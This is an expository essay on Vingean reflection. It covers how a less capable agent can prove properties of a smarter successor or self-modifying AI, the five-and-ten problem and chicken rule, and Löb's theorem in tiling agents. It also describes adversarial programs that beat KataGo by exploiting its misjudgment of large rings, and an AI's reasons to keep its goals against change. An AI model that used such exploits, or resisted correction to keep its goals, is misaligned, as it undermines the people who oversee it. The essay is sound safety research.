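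Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* starts from the claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It then applies this claim to agents that build other agents or modify their own code. Such an agent must approve a smarter successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, what it will observe, or what internal states it will pass through.

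An agent that can't establish which action its successor will take might still establish that the successor will choose every action by a particular criterion. Vingean reflection is reasoning about successors in such general terms.

The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) because people can play it perfectly themselves. The rules make the machine's moves on the grid predictable, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that the machine may have options outside the game. It might use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

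Like Yampolskiy's proof, the principle has to exclude predictions that people get from a machine. One commenter on Arbital asks whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

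Unpredictability also doesn't show that an agent is smart. Arbital notes that a program can surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than a person overall. Stronger players also have trouble predicting weaker ones. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* observes that Kasparov would expect a beginner to blunder eventually but wouldn't know when. So an agent's surprising actions are no reason to expect it to achieve its goal, and we need independent evidence of its competence.

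### What an inspection of Deep Blue could prove

Yudkowsky's examples justify confidence about results but don't prove them. Two years later, the Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) stated explicitly what the institute hoped to prove. It says that we can't guarantee the final outcome of an agent's interaction with its environment, but we may be able to guarantee what the agent is trying to do, given its knowledge. For example, we can't determine by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but we might find that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

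A simplified chess program shows how such an inspection could become a proof. The program scores every legal move in turn and keeps the best one so far in a variable, which it updates whenever it finds a move with a higher score. "The stored move scores at least as high as every move examined so far" is an invariant. It is true after the first move, and each comparison preserves it. Every position has finitely many legal moves, so if the scoring always finishes, the program eventually examines them all. If A(x) is the move it then plays in position x, we have

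score(x, A(x)) ≥ score(x, a) for every legal move a.

This is a theorem about the program's decision criterion, and its proof doesn't require calculating any scores. If a programmer changes "higher" to "lower" in the comparison, the new program looks for the move with the worst score, and its moves are just as hard to predict. Anyone who reads the code can tell the two programs apart, even without being able to predict what either will play.

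The theorem leaves open whether a high score is related to winning. Deep Blue could rarely search to the end of the game, so like other chess programs, it looked some number of moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were. An inspection would show that it looked for positions with high estimates, but if the estimates were poor, it would pursue bad positions.

The phrase "given its knowledge" allows for such mistakes, as long as we can say which parts of a program are its goal and which are its knowledge. Deep Blue's code contains only numerical estimates that the program maximizes. People can interpret winning as its goal and the estimates as fallible beliefs about how to win. A proof about the goal must include that interpretation in its specification, and the interpretation can be wrong.

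### A million code changes

Yudkowsky and colleagues want the guarantee to cover how the agent rewrites itself. They think this might be possible because the rewriting happens on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic, unlike the outside world. They also think it is necessary. The agent can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but to improve itself it may have to make a million code changes in sequence without a single catastrophic error. It may be unable to correct a change that damages its goal, because it will judge that change by the damaged goal.

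An agent that uses its present goals to judge a proposed change will usually have a reason to keep those goals. The paper gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would probably refuse it. A common objection is that a powerful AI could rewrite any goal its designers gave it, but being able to change a goal doesn't mean that it will.

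The argument holds only if the AI can correctly foresee the result of modifying itself. Gandhi might still take the pill if it were labeled "aspirin". An agent that wants to keep its goal therefore needs a way to check what each change will do.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares a self-modifying AI's task to that of engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors and can't patch it after selling it. The engineers prove that the design is correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine verifying it. Neither can do the job alone. A person checking ten billion steps will probably miss an error, and the theorem-proving programs of the time couldn't design and prove a whole chip because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. Yudkowsky suggested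 that an AI might combine the engineers' inventiveness with the machine's reliability and use both on its own code. It might then keep its goals through many changes, and people could know that it would.

Engineers can prove things about a chip's outputs without predicting them. For example, a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. A proof that the circuit adds correctly covers every input, and the engineers don't have to work out the sums.

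The division of labour also means that people don't have to trust whoever finds the proof. The program that checks a proof can be much simpler than the one that finds it. If the checker works correctly and its proof system is sound, any proof it accepts establishes its conclusion, even if the proof came from a superintelligence that people can't understand.

But the comparison makes the AI case look stronger than it is in two ways. Engineers can write down exactly what an adder should do, but nobody has done this for a friendly agent. Engineers also check a chip with tools that aren't part of its design. A self-modifying agent may be changing the prover and checker it relies on, and then the limits on what a proof system can prove about itself become important.

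### What the forecasts rest on

The confidence in Yudkowsky's examples comes from several sources, and only some of them resemble a proof. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* argues that the examples are ordinary cases of control. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter adds that we know exactly how a thermostat chooses its actions, and almost enough about a driver to duplicate the driver's actions. We know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, so we have to rely on his track record.

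The thermostat is the only one of these for which we could derive the forecast from the design. Someone who knows the circuit and the heater's power can show that the room will stay close to 20°C, provided it never loses heat faster than the heater supplies it. The forecast about Kasparov depends on his wanting to win, which we normally take for granted because of the rules and the occasion. If someone had secretly paid him to lose, his skill and record would be the same, but the forecast would be wrong.

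A record of past behaviour may fit more than one goal, which was also the problem for the designers of the red-floor robot. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky describes a person who drives to the supermarket but really wants to avoid starving, so she wouldn't go if she knew the shelves were empty. One commenter objects that people often drive to the supermarket on Saturdays out of habit, even when it has stopped being a good idea. A year of successful trips fits all these explanations, which predict different behaviour only on the day the supermarket is empty.

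The forecast can fail even when the goal is clear and the record is excellent. The standard example is KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than the best human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs solely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed while each adversary played against it repeatedly. When an adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

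The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won more than 99 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. Human amateurs could easily beat this adversary, and KataGo could easily beat the amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle, because the system gives each player a single number and always predicts that the higher-rated player will do better.

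The early passes depended on a scoring convention that people don't normally use, but a later attack did not. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. This adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

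*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three later defences: training KataGo on hand-constructed positions based on the attack, training it against a series of new adversaries, and giving it a neural network with a different architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

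KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would do against the kinds of opponent it had already played, but the adversaries searched for positions outside that record. This is a practical reason to want a proof, since a statement that holds for every situation x also holds for the ones an adversary picks.

As far as anyone can tell, KataGo went on choosing the moves that its search and its network rated best during the attacks, but the network's ratings were badly wrong. The losses therefore don't show that its goal had changed. They are also an example of a program with the right goal losing, and the 2010 paper did not guarantee that such a program would succeed. Inspecting KataGo's search code could have established how it used the ratings, but it would not have revealed the mistake about rings, which was somewhere in the network's millions of learned numbers.

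## What an agent can prove about itself without foreseeing its own choice

Unlike engineers verifying a chip, a self-modifying agent has to reason about its own program. In the LessWrong thread "Two Straw Men Fighting", the user Unknowns argued that no AI can predict its own decisions in detail before making them. Unknowns said that having the source code doesn't help, because the AI has to run the code to find out what it returns.

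Another commenter answered with a short program that makes the agent self-destruct if it is underwater and otherwise calls a function too complicated to analyse. As long as the agent doesn't modify itself, it can read the first instruction and prove, without running anything, that it will self-destruct if it falls into the water. Unknowns replied that no intelligent program would contain such an instruction, and that predicting its effect would be like predicting that you would die if something crushed your brain.

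The replies also pointed out that an AI can improve a module without perfectly predicting its behaviour. Suppose it has a module that factors whole numbers by brute force. It could switch to the number field sieve, a much faster method, even though it can't tell exactly how the new module will behave without running it. To switch safely, it needs to prove the general property that the new module always returns the right factors. Unknowns agreed that an AI can predict some aspects of its behaviour.

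They still disagreed about which aspects count as decisions. One commenter thought a designer might want some rigid instructions, because an agent that can show its source code and prove it will keep a promise has an advantage in negotiations. Unknowns answered that the AI would experience keeping such a promise the way people experience a reflex, whereas while making a decision it has to consider several options possible, so it can't already know which it will take. The commenter objected that any code leading from inputs to a decision is part of the decision algorithm, however it feels to the AI.

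The objection is fair for the underwater program. But the point about treating several options as possible can be made precise for agents that choose by proving theorems, and it limits which general properties they can prove about themselves.

### Having to run the code

Suppose an agent needs a million steps to reach a decision. If it runs a copy of itself to predict the decision, the copy also needs a million steps, so the prediction arrives no earlier than the decision would have. An exact copy would also start by running a copy of itself, and the process would never end.

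The agent may find a proof that is shorter than the run, as it does for the underwater instruction. Even without a shorter proof, someone could write out a finished run, step by step, as a proof of what the program returns. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, applies this to agents that know their own source code and reason in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Such an agent's actual decision is provable in its own proof system. Nesov writes that the best we can hope for is that the agent won't happen to find the proof before it has decided.

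Having to run the code can keep an agent ignorant of its decision for a while, but it doesn't make the decision unprovable. Nesov hopes for this ignorance because some agents choose badly if they learn their decision too early.

### Defying the prediction

*Unknowns* could also have appealed to Ismael's box, which flashes a different colour from the one it is told it will flash. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a deterministic calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future states. Donald MacKay made a related argument about people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a scientist works out from the state of my brain what I am about to choose. If I come to believe her prediction, my brain is no longer in the state she based it on. She may be right to believe the prediction as long as she keeps it to herself, but it doesn't follow that I would be right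 to believe it.

Whether an agent can defy an announced prediction depends on how it responds to hearing one. The prediction is correct if the agent, having heard it, acts as predicted. If a contrarian orders coffee when told "You will order tea" and tea when told "You will order coffee", neither prediction can be correct. But "You will order tea" is correct for someone who orders tea whatever she hears. "You will order a hot drink" is correct even for the contrarian, as long as he orders tea or coffee. So it can be safe to announce a general property of an agent's choice even when it isn't safe to announce the choice itself.

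The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi made the stronger claim that a rational agent can't assign any probabilities to the options it is choosing among. Levi's phrase for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's self-prediction argument excludes only certainty. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebuts several of the main arguments for Spohn and Levi's claim and argues that an agent can rationally have such probabilities.

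In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) observes that much of the discussion concerns unhappy cases, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. Hieronymi turns to happy cases, in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. These cases are common enough to make Levi's claim hard to accept in full. For example, a woman can be nearly sure that she will take a job while she is still weighing the offer. But even if Levi is right about the individual options under deliberation, an agent can still predict what is true of all of them.

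Nesov (2024), in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, grants that a superintelligence might be better than you at working out your decisions, but denies that it can make them for you. If it shows you a formal proof of what you will do, you can ignore the proof and act differently, in which case the situation where you read a correct proof never really happens. The proof can be the reason for your behaviour only if you defer to such proofs, which he considers "no way to live".

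One commenter replied that the superintelligence would look for a proof P such that showing you P leads you to do what P predicts, or in the notation above, a p with f(p) = p. Nesov answered that extreme manipulation replaces the agent with something else, so the resulting decision isn't really yours. Nesov was addressing whose decision it is. On prediction, the commenter is right that a suitable p may exist, though not for a thorough contrarian.

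Nesov says in the comments that acting against the proof is an instance of the *chicken rule*, which he had proposed years earlier for programs that choose their actions by finding proofs.

### An agent that chooses by proving

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why anyone would want such a program. Someone playing a video game is outside it and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, but an agent in the real world is part of the world it is trying to influence. That world may contain copies of the agent, or other agents that predict it, so there is no single place where its action enters.

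Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, represents the world as a program U that returns a payoff and contains the agent, a program A. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, an approach to choosing when the environment may depend on the agent's decision procedure.) Neither program has any inputs, and A has the source code of both. For every available action a, A looks for a number u such that T proves

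A() = a → U() = u,

or in words, "if I do a, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

The model's main test is Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1,000. A second box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. In Slepnev's version, U runs A once to get the prediction and again to get the actual choice. From U's code alone, T can prove that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If the agent uses these proofs, it takes only the second box and gets the $1,000,000.

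In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) argues that A can influence U's output, even though U's code already determines it, because A can control whether statements about its own decision are true. A usually can't infer whether "A() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1, and other facts about U follow from that.

The procedure's weak point is the arrow ("if P, then Q"), which in logic is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains that if the proof system is sound, the agent will really get the payoff proved for the action it takes. But soundness doesn't guarantee that the payoffs proved for other actions are accurate, because "if I do this, I get nothing" is true of any action the agent doesn't take, even an excellent one.

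### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* considers an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and receives the value of the bill it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 bill pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Since the $10 bill pays more, one would expect the search to fail.

It succeeds. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0."

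1. Suppose T proves S.
2. Then the agent, if it searches long enough, finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and takes the $5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if T proves S, then S is true.
5. T can itself carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem T proves S.

The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5. Such a proof is called *spurious*. T hasn't proved anything false, since the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't help the agent either, because its choice makes the second half of S true.

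Demski gives a human comparison in the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018). Suppose you know that you will take the $10. Asked what would happen if you took the $5, you might reason that you'd never do that unless you had gone blind. This absurd belief does no harm, because you are taking the better bill anyway. The agent instead knows that it will take the $5, and its absurd belief about taking the $10 keeps it from finding out that it should have taken the $10.

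*Embedded Agency* acknowledges that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. A fairer agent would look for proofs about both bills, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill they showed to be better. It would take the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But rewriting the universe as an equivalent program that is harder to predict can make the genuine proofs longer than the spurious ones.

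Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the problematic argument works only if the agent knows enough about its search order. It must know that if there is a proof that the $10 pays 0, it will find that proof before any proof that the $10 pays something else. Without this knowledge, the agent can't always infer from the existence of a proof that it will act on that proof.

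*Embedded Agency* argues that making an agent slightly unsure of itself, on the grounds that its hardware might fail, often doesn't prevent spurious reasoning. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously about that case. Uncertainty can also create new bad expectations. Suppose a robot nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It might expect turning right to be disastrous, because a robot that turned right would be malfunctioning. It might then keep turning left for that reason, without having learned anything about what lies to the right.

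### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to make the agent first check for proofs about its own choice. For each action on its list, the agent checks whether T proves that it won't take that action, and if so, it takes the action at once. In a comment under Slepnev's post, Nesov gives his original wording as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". People also call the rule "playing chicken with the universe".

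In the five-and-ten problem, T can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 pays 10. If T also proved that it pays 0, the two statements would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and T would have proved a falsehood. A sound T therefore never proves the spurious statement. The agent finds only the correct payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the $10. Löb's theorem can no longer be used to construct the spurious proof, because a proof of S would lead the agent to take the $10 and make S false.

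In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Shmi asked how an agent could act contrary to its own algorithm. Nesov replied that the rule is part of the algorithm. A program that examines its own code needs a response to every result it might get, including results that will never occur. The programmer can choose any response, and the one in this rule ensures that a sound system never produces the result that triggers it.

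To apply the rule fully, the agent must know whether T proves a statement, however long the proof. Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. A program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one halts only if the proof exists.

Nesov's 2012 post describes a version that a real computer could run. Suppose we know that the honest proofs about both actions have length at most L, and that the agent examines proofs in order of length. It will decide by the time it has examined the proofs of length L, so a spurious proof can affect the decision only if it is no longer than L. Combining such a proof with the honest proof about the same action gives a proof that the agent won't take that action, and this proof is at most a few steps longer than 2L. The agent can therefore first examine all proofs up to that length and apply the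 chicken rule to what it finds. One commenter objected that the search limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might also make the honest proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in his version of Newcomb's problem.

The rule also requires a proof system that proves every consequence of its theorems. Scott Garrabrant notes under *Decision Theory* that a theorem prover that misses some consequences might fail to prove "I take the $5" but still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The second statement wouldn't trigger the rule, so the spurious argument could use it instead.

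Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also says it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule. If the agent deleted it, any proof that relied on the rule would no longer apply.

Benson-Tilsen proves that one class of agents needs a form of the chicken rule. These agents have a halting oracle and know their own search order. For each action, they go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one that the theory T proves. If T proved that the agent won't take an action, every payoff for that action would be provable, and the agent would record whichever it tried first. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent can be sure of the best available result in every universe the theorem covers only if it first tries an infinite payoff, or the highest one possible. An action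 that T had ruled out would then appear to have the highest payoff, so the agent would choose it, much as it would under the chicken rule. The theorem applies only to this search procedure, so it doesn't show that every agent that can reason about itself needs the rule.

### What the chicken rule puts out of reach

If T is sound, such an agent can't use it to rule out any action on its list. Let A(x) be the agent's action in situation x, as before, and suppose that T proves A(x) ≠ b for some action b on the list. In situation x, the agent goes through the list and takes the first action that T proves it won't take. That may be b or an earlier action. Either way, T has proved that the agent won't take an action that it does take, so T isn't sound.

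The same holds for general properties. If T proved "For every x, A(x) ≠ b", it would also prove A(x) ≠ b for the current situation, and the rule would apply. The agent therefore can't prove "I never do b" in T, even if it never does b. For the agent with the two bills, "I never take the $5" is true but unprovable in T.

The problem remains even if the property doesn't mention b. Suppose P is "harms nobody", and T can prove that b would harm somebody in some situation x. If T proved that all the agent's actions have P, T would also prove that A(x) ≠ b. So the agent can't prove in T that it never harms anyone if its list contains even one action that T can prove harmful in some situation. The proof that the doubled chess count is even avoids this problem because that program has no rule that depends on proofs about its output.

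The agent can still prove that its action will have a property shared by every action on its list. If each action is an even number, "My output is always even" rules out none of them, so it doesn't trigger the rule.

An agent can also still prove statements about the consequences of its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nesov points out that an agent can reach cooperation by proving "If I cooperate, the other player cooperates" and "If I defect, the other player defects". Only the unconditional statement "I cooperate" has to stay unprovable until the agent decides. So the agent can find a reason to cooperate without first learning that it will. But it can't prove in advance that it will keep a promise, at least while breaking the promise is on its list of possible actions.

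*What I Think, If Not Why* asks for a guarantee about an AI's search criterion. T can prove something close from A's code, namely that either the chicken rule applies or the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it found. To rule out the first case, T would have to prove that the rule never applies, and therefore that there is some statement T doesn't prove. Since an inconsistent system proves every statement, T would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The simplified chess program in the previous section needs no such qualification, because its choice doesn't depend on what T proves.

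With Nesov's limited search, the restriction is only temporary. T contains a proof that the agent won't take the $5, because writing out the agent's whole run would prove it. But the proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

### What an observer can prove

Slepnev proves what his agent will do in Newcomb's problem by assuming that the agent's proof system is sound. An observer can carry out this proof in a different system from the agent's. If the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the observer can use ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent itself couldn't use a system that can carry out the proof and have that system remain sound. The system would prove that the agent won't take both boxes, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take both. For this reason, a reader worried in the comments that Slepnev's proof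 was impossible.

The same reasoning lets an observer prove that the agent with the two bills never takes the $5. Its designers could even show it their proof without changing its choice. Unlike Ismael's box, which would act contrary to any prediction it received, this agent reacts only to proofs in T, and the designers' proof uses an assumption that T can't prove.

An agent given the observer's stronger system still can't foresee its own choice. If it reasons in ZFC and applies the chicken rule to proofs in ZFC, it is a different agent, and ZFC can't prove that the new agent avoids a listed action. To prove that, an observer would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

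The agent can at least prove what would follow if its proof system were trustworthy. Commenters under Slepnev's post worked out what this requires assuming. If T is consistent, the chicken rule never applies to the first action the agent checks. When there are only two actions, the rule never applies to the second one either, provided T stays consistent after we add "T is consistent" as an axiom. T can prove both results, so in the five-and-ten problem it can prove "If T is still consistent with that axiom added, I take the $10." This proof doesn't trigger the rule, because T can't prove the condition. Yudkowsky's 2005 definition of friendliness allowed conditional proofs of this kind.

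### Taking the action off the list

Designers who want the agent to prove "I never do b" can remove b from the list. The chicken rule then never applies to b, and every path through the code returns some other action. T can prove this from the code without assuming its own soundness.

This is also the best case for the distinction Unknowns draws between reflexes and decisions. If b isn't on the list, the agent can be certain that it won't do b, but it never considers b. Otherwise, it has to leave open whether it will do b until it has compared b with the alternatives. The underwater program's self-destruction is a reflex, because it happens before the program calls the function that makes its complicated decisions.

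Removing an action is harder when its effects depend on the situation. "Send this message" may be harmless in one situation but disastrous in another, and deleting it could make the agent useless. The designers could instead add a filter that checks each action in the current situation and allows only those that pass onto the list. T could then prove that every action the agent takes has passed the filter. The delivery robot's map worked this way, and the filter likewise depends on a good description of harm.

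Not every agent needs the chicken rule. A chess program scores each move by treating it as an input. It doesn't derive consequences from the statement that it will play the move, so it can learn that it won't play a move without misjudging what the move would do. Benson-Tilsen notes that his agent could similarly compute what would happen if an arbitrary program took a given action in its place. In his simple universes, this would always give the correct payoffs. He keeps the riskier method because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize copies of themselves. For those agents, the consequences of a choice may depend on what else has to be true if they make it.

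For an agent that does use the rule, the distinction between general properties and particular actions fails whenever a general property settles whether the agent will take some listed action. With two bills on the list, "I never take the $5" leaves only the $10, so proving the general statement would amount to predicting the choice. The agent still can't prove "I never do b" in T when the list has a hundred actions, even though that statement leaves ninety-nine possibilities and would hardly count as a prediction. To prove its own friendliness without assuming that T is sound or consistent, such an agent would need a list on which T can't prove any action unfriendly.

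## Whether an agent can vouch for a successor whose actions it cannot predict

An agent's possible actions may include building a successor, and whether that harms anyone depends on everything the successor does afterwards. The agent that builds the successor, called its parent, can't check those later actions one at a time. A successor that thinks a thousand times faster makes more choices in an hour than its parent could review in a month, and many of them will concern situations that neither has met yet. So Vinge's Principle applies, and the parent has to approve a rule for choosing actions and show that whatever the rule picks will be acceptable.

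Vingean reflection is the problem of whether an agent can vouch for a successor whose actions it cannot predict. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announces a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They treat it as one part of keeping a self-improving agent's effects in line with human interests, because the first agent has to reason reliably about its future versions.

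### A suggester nobody has to trust

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple model of a rule that a parent might approve. Their agent has a suggester, which may be very clever and which nobody fully trusts. In each situation x, the suggester proposes an action a together with a formal proof in T. A verifier checks the proof. The agent also has a fallback policy f, which gives a default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. The proof must establish that

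EU(x, a) ≥ EU(x, f(x)),

where EU is expected utility, the value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If it is invalid or missing, the agent takes the fallback action.

Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback policy, whatever the suggester proposes. They don't need to calculate EU for any particular action.

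In this model, an action determines both what the agent does to the outside world and which program runs next, so self-modification needs no special treatment. Leaving the program unchanged counts as choosing an identical successor.

### The induction over rewrites

Suppose an agent replaces itself many times, and call the versions A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. Let P be the property of doing nothing harmful and of accepting a rewrite only with a proof in T that the new version also has P. The second half of P prevents a rewrite from removing the requirement. A short induction then covers every version:

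1. The designers prove that A₀ has P.
2. If Aₙ has P, it replaces itself with Aₙ₊₁ only after finding a proof in T that Aₙ₊₁ has P.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so Aₙ₊₁ has P.
4. Therefore every version has P, however many there are.

This argument doesn't predict any actions, but line 3 depends on T being sound. The designers can reasonably assume this if T is ordinary arithmetic or set theory, and they already relied on T for line 1.

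The hard part for Aₙ is finding the proof that line 2 mentions. This may be easy if the successor runs every action through a fixed filter, because the proof can follow the code. But suppose the successor takes only actions that it has itself proved harmless in T. By reading the code, Aₙ can show that T proves each of the successor's actions harmless. To conclude that the actions *are* harmless, Aₙ must also prove in T, for every action a, "If T proves that a is harmless, then a is harmless."

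### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Gödel's methods let us construct such a self-referential sentence for any statement S. Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S", because that is what L amounts to.
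2. T also proves that T proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can carry out.
3. Combining these, T proves S.
4. T can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
5. By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". So it proves "if T proves L, then S".
6. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By steps 1 to 3, T proves S.

Let S be "action a is harmless". Unless T already proves S, the parent cannot prove in T that a successor's proof of S would be reliable. The parent therefore cannot replace checking each action with general trust in the successor's proofs, because it can establish that trust only for actions that T can prove harmless without it.

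Adding this trust to T as an axiom doesn't help. If T contains "if T proves that a is harmless, then a is harmless" for every action a, Löb's theorem implies that T proves every action harmless, including harmful ones. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the suggester model, T would prove that the successor's fallback policy is the worst possible policy, because every action would be provably at least as good, so the verifier would accept anything. The problem is even worse if the parent trusts T on all subjects, because T would then prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent.

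Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being smarter, since a parent that reasons in T can't approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

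### A chain that runs out

A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T0 be a standard system such as ZFC set theory. T1 adds to T0 the axiom "If T0 proves S, then S" for every statement S. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and T3 adds them about T2. Löb's theorem allows this because each system's added axioms are about the system below it, not about itself.

An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs in T2, and for each statement it has an axiom that the statement is true if T2 proves it. The T2 agent can approve a T1 agent in the same way, and the T1 agent can approve a T0 agent. The T0 agent has no axioms about the reliability of any system, so it can't use this argument to approve a successor, and a chain that starts from T3 ends after three rewrites.

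Fallenstein and Soares start from T7, which allows seven rewrites. They note that every system in this series is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that many set theorists are willing to assume. Designers could instead start with T1,000,000,000, which would cover the billion rewrites that Yudkowsky asked for. But an agent that has to approve its own continued operation once a second would use up a billion approvals in about 32 years.

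An agent whose system includes all of T0, T1, T2 and so on can approve a successor that uses any one of them, perhaps the trillionth. But that successor can approve only agents that use lower-numbered systems, so the chain of approvals still ends eventually. This decline is also odd for a self-improving agent, since each version trusts fewer proofs than the one before, even if it is better at everything else.

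### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong when agents trust their successors' reasoning. This is a reason for caution about treating the obstacle as a technicality that a better logic would remove.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. Either way, the button will get pressed, so it may as well wait. Every later version faces the same situation and reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

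In the suggester model, pressing is the fallback action and has a value of 1. Waiting has whatever value the next version achieves. If T includes the axioms of self-trust, the agent can prove that the next version does at least as well as pressing, and therefore that waiting is acceptable. The proof is valid in T, but the conclusion is false, which is possible because T is inconsistent with these axioms included.

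Without those axioms, an agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete the proof, so it takes the fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The descending chain also ensures that the button gets pressed. The T3, T2 and T1 agents may each wait because they trust the next agent in the chain, but the T0 agent has no successor it can trust, so it presses the button. Each delay lowers the index, which provides the countdown needed to prove a liveness property. A repair that lets the chain continue without end loses this countdown, so it needs another way to ensure that the work gets done.

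### Keeping the chain going

Fallenstein found in 2013 that there can be an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each system proves that the next is sound for a limited class of statements. The indices go up, from Tn to Tn+1, so the agent never runs out of systems. Each statement in the class must say that some condition holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check the condition at any given time. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time t" is such a condition if the environment is computable. "Somebody eventually presses the button" doesn't have this form, because no check at a particular time can refute it.

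This fits safety properties well, and Fallenstein and Soares extend it to benefits by discounting the future. Suppose rewards at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all later rewards together are worth at most 1/1024 of the total. The rewards so far therefore give upper and lower bounds on the final sum at any time, so the claim that one policy does at least as well as another can be restated as a claim about all times. Discounting also makes endless delay unattractive, since a late button press is worth almost nothing, but it makes the agent care very little about the distant future.

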